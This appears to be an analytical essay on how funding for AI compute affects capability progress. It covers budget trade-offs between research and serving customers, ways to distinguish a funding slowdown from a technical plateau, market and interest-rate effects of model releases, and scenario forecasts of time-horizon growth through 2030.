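A developer short of money would have good reason to prioritize serving customers over research. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic brought in $6.84 of revenue for each dollar it spent on serving customers, while a dollar spent on research brought in nothing until a better model was ready. St. Amant and colleagues at Microsoft describe the same competition for scarce machines inside cloud companies, where the use with the higher return on capital has a stronger case for getting them.

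Suppose a developer divides its spending as Anthropic does and its budget falls by 20%. If it keeps spending the same amount on serving paying customers, spending on everything else falls by 27%. If it also protects the final training run, spending on experiments has to fall by more than 27%. The next model might then arrive on time and with the planned amount of compute, and the damage would appear only in later models, which would draw on fewer new ideas.

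Anthropic hasn't had to choose between research and customers. Although it says compute is scarce, it used two thirds of its supply for research. When demand exceeded capacity in the third quarter, it bought $5 billion of expensive short-term compute, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*. It could afford this because it had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments. A developer with less cash might have moved chips from research to serving customers, but if it cut research for long, it would also lose customers once rivals released better models.

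### Why training can outgrow the stock for a while

Training compute could keep growing fivefold a year for a while after growth in the stock of chips slows, as Epoch AI expected, because final training runs use a small share of developers' compute and that share can rise. If research uses half of a developer's compute and final runs use a tenth of that half, final runs take 5% of the year's chip-hours.

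For training compute to grow fivefold a year while the total stock of compute grows 2.2-fold, the share of the stock used for final training runs must rise 2.3-fold a year. That share would go from 5% to 11% after one year, 26% after two and 59% after three. Final runs would use half of all research compute by the second year and need more than the total by the third.

As a result, compute for experiments would grow by a factor of 2.6 over the two years, instead of 4.8 if the shares had stayed the same. Published figures for training compute could therefore still show strong growth for two years after a funding slowdown had begun to hold back research. A developer's total spending on compute is a better early sign of the slowdown.

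### Telling a funding slowdown from a technical plateau

A funding slowdown makes effective compute grow more slowly, but each doubling still improves models as much as before. In a technical plateau, each doubling improves models less than the last, however much money is available.

| What to look at | In a funding slowdown | In a technical plateau |
|---|---|---|
| Improvement per doubling of effective compute | holds steady | shrinks |
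| Developers whose budgets keep growing | keep pace while others fall behind | slow down too |
| Cheaper models | keep improving | soon slow down as well |

The improvement per doubling of effective compute comes closest to capturing the actual difference, but outsiders can hardly measure it. Researchers usually infer algorithmic progress from capabilities, so they can't use the resulting estimate of effective compute to judge whether capabilities have held up. They can avoid this circularity by comparing small and large models that one developer trained with the same methods, as Whitfill and colleagues did with Llama and Qwen. A much flatter relationship between compute and time horizon in new model families than in older ones would be good evidence of a plateau, but a developer would have to be willing to publish the training compute of a whole family.

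Comparing each developer's own progress before and after its funding changed is more useful than comparing developers with each other, especially if the change had nothing to do with the developer's models, as when a lender reaches its limit on AI debt. Comparing developers with each other is easier, but success attracts money, so a well-funded company may be ahead because it was already better. A large stock of compute also doesn't guarantee the lead. Anthropic was almost certainly well behind OpenAI in compute at the end of 2025, yet its revenue was well ahead by the third quarter of 2026.

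Cheaper models have kept improving. Anthropic says its Opus 5.5 model, released in September 2026, cut the cost per task by about 40% compared with Opus 5. A developer can make such gains without a larger budget, so these gains should continue for some time in a funding slowdown. But they could also continue after a plateau at the frontier, because developers of cheap models learn from the best ones. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude to train its own models. When cheap models are only catching up, their gains are weak evidence about whether the frontier can still advance. A new method that cuts the cost of the best models is stronger evidence that technical progress continues.

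A flat line could have several other causes. A test stops showing progress once models solve nearly all of it, and estimates based on it become unreliable before that. METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 already spanned an elevenfold range, so a year of halved growth could easily go unnoticed.

Safety decisions affected the record in 2026. OpenAI paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks in August and halted more training in September after a security incident. It also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of internal safety tests, Reuters reported. On a chart of released models, the missing model would look like slower progress, although OpenAI had already trained it. Dating models by when their training ended would correct for withheld releases, if developers disclosed those dates. A shortage of chips or power also slows compute growth, as a shortage of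 money does, and the table doesn't show which is responsible. Chip sales and rental prices are better for distinguishing them.

### How AI results move markets

Funding affects capabilities, and news about capabilities also affects how much funding is available. The best-known case is DeepSeek's release of its R1 reasoning model on 20 January 2025. R1 came close to the best American models, and DeepSeek had reported a training cost of only about $5.6 million for V3, the model it was built on. On 27 January, NVIDIA's shares fell 17%, which took almost $600 billion off its market value.

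Progress in AI had thus lowered the value of the main supplier of AI chips, because investors feared that developers would need fewer of them. Part of that fear rested on a poor comparison, since DeepSeek's figure covered one final run and left out the earlier experiments, which usually cost several times as much. The hyperscalers later spent more than $400 billion on capex that year. NVIDIA also did not need to sell shares at the lower price. A similar fall in the value of a developer about to raise equity could have reduced its compute budget within months.

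Revenue also links capabilities to funding, but more slowly. Anthropic's revenue rose 147% in the second quarter of 2026 but only 45% in the third, according to figures in Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*. Blodget (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth just flattened (really)*, estimated that revenue had barely grown between July and September, and named this and rising interest rates as likely reasons for the fall in neocloud shares.

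But Anthropic said it had too little compute for its customers that quarter, so its growth may have slowed for lack of supply. It reported annualised revenue of $81 billion at the end of October, well above the third quarter's pace of $68 billion. If investors mistake a compute shortage for weak demand and withdraw, they worsen it, and the next quarter's revenue then seems to confirm their view.

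Expectations about AI could also change interest rates for everyone. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argue in *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates* (2024) that if investors expected AI to bring very rapid growth, real rates (interest rates after inflation) would rise. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, so borrowers must offer them more. The standard formula is:

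r = δ + θ × g

Here r is the real interest rate, g is expected growth in consumption, θ measures how strongly people prefer steady consumption to rising consumption, and δ measures how much they discount the future, including for the chance that they won't live to see it. With δ at 1% and θ at 1, raising expected growth from 2% to 10% lifts the real rate from 3% to 11%. Fear that AI will kill everyone also lifts the real rate, by raising δ, because people save less when they think they are less likely to live to spend the money.

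An eight-point rise in the cost of capital, from 6% to 14%, would raise the yearly cost of Van Nieuwerburgh's $41 billion campus from $7.8 billion to $10.1 billion, or 30%. Investors who expected 10% growth would probably also expect AI revenue high enough to cover the extra cost. Companies without AI income would find the higher cost of capital harder to cover.

In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi looked for such reactions in American bond yields around major model releases in 2023 and 2024. On average, long-term yields, including those on inflation-protected government bonds, fell after a release and stayed lower for weeks. In their model, this means investors either came to expect less growth or came to see extreme outcomes, such as extinction or unlimited abundance, as less likely.

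The finding doesn't refute Chow and colleagues, whose argument is about what rates would be if investors expected explosive growth. A release can be impressive and still fall short of what investors had feared or hoped for. But the finding suggests that new models made borrowing slightly cheaper in those years. The sample ends before AI companies became some of the world's largest borrowers. The steep rise in Treasury yields in 2026 is also hard to read as a forecast of AI-driven growth, because inflation, government borrowing and the hyperscalers' own bond sales can all push yields up.

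### One trend under three funding paths

A forecast can make its assumption about funding explicit. Suppose the time horizon has been doubling every four months, close to its recent pace, while a developer's compute spending tripled each year. Sites already under construction protect the developer from changes in funding until the end of 2028, after which funding follows one of three paths. Computation per dollar keeps growing 1.35-fold a year on all three paths.

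| Yearly compute spending from 2029 | Growth of compute per year | Doubling time of the horizon | Horizon at the end of 2030, compared with 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| keeps tripling | 4.1-fold | 4 months | 64 times as long |
| grows 64%, as OpenAI's July 2026 plan implies | 2.2-fold | 5 to 7 months | 11 to 25 times |
| stays flat | 1.35-fold | 7 to 19 months | 2 to 12 times |

The slower end of each range assumes that horizon growth slows in proportion to compute growth. The faster end assumes that AI systems doing research offset about half of that slowdown. Comparing 2030 with 2028 also removes the need to know the exact starting horizon.

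The middle row then becomes a testable forecast: if compute spending grows 64% a year from 2029, the horizon will be 11 to 25 times as long two years later. The forecaster was wrong about the technology if spending grows at that rate and the horizon falls outside that range, but much slower spending growth would leave the forecast untested.

An average alone would hide the differences between the three paths. With probabilities of 30%, 50% and 20%, the average is about 30 times, which matches none of the paths and comes mostly from the top row. A change in financing conditions should first change those probabilities, and should change the estimates within each row only if it also reveals something about the technology.

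### Does the trend already include investment?

One might object that forecasting funding separately only adds errors. Better models have brought in more revenue and investment, which paid for more compute, which produced better models. If this cycle is dependable, a simple trend line through past capabilities already reflects the growth in funding.

There is good evidence so far for simply extending the trend. Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* finds that AI revenue has more than kept pace with investment over the past year. Growth surged again in 2026, although, as Epoch AI wrote that August, it had seemed natural to expect threefold or fourfold growth to fade as the companies got bigger. In a case study of Anthropic the same month, Epoch AI concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth in frontier compute. People who predicted that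 money would run out have mostly been wrong, and for forecasts up to about 2028, extending the trend may well be more accurate than using a financial model.

The argument is weaker for later years. Investment and capabilities have risen together since 2019, with no long period in which funding fell while research continued, so the data can't show what a fall would do. Even a funding boom also can't make it worthwhile to extend training runs past nine months, or let a developer use more than 100% of its own compute.

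The larger difference between 2023 and 2026 is the scale of spending. In 2023, a developer could double a budget of a few hundred million dollars with the help of one rich partner. In the first nine months of 2026, the capex of Meta, Amazon, Oracle, Google and Microsoft equalled 2.3% of American GDP, and their third-quarter capex was 118% higher than a year earlier. If capex kept growing at that rate, it would reach about 24% of today's GDP in 2029. Companies could spend that much only if AI had already made the economy far larger, so anyone who extends the capability trend into the 2030s without a slowdown is also forecasting an economic transformation.
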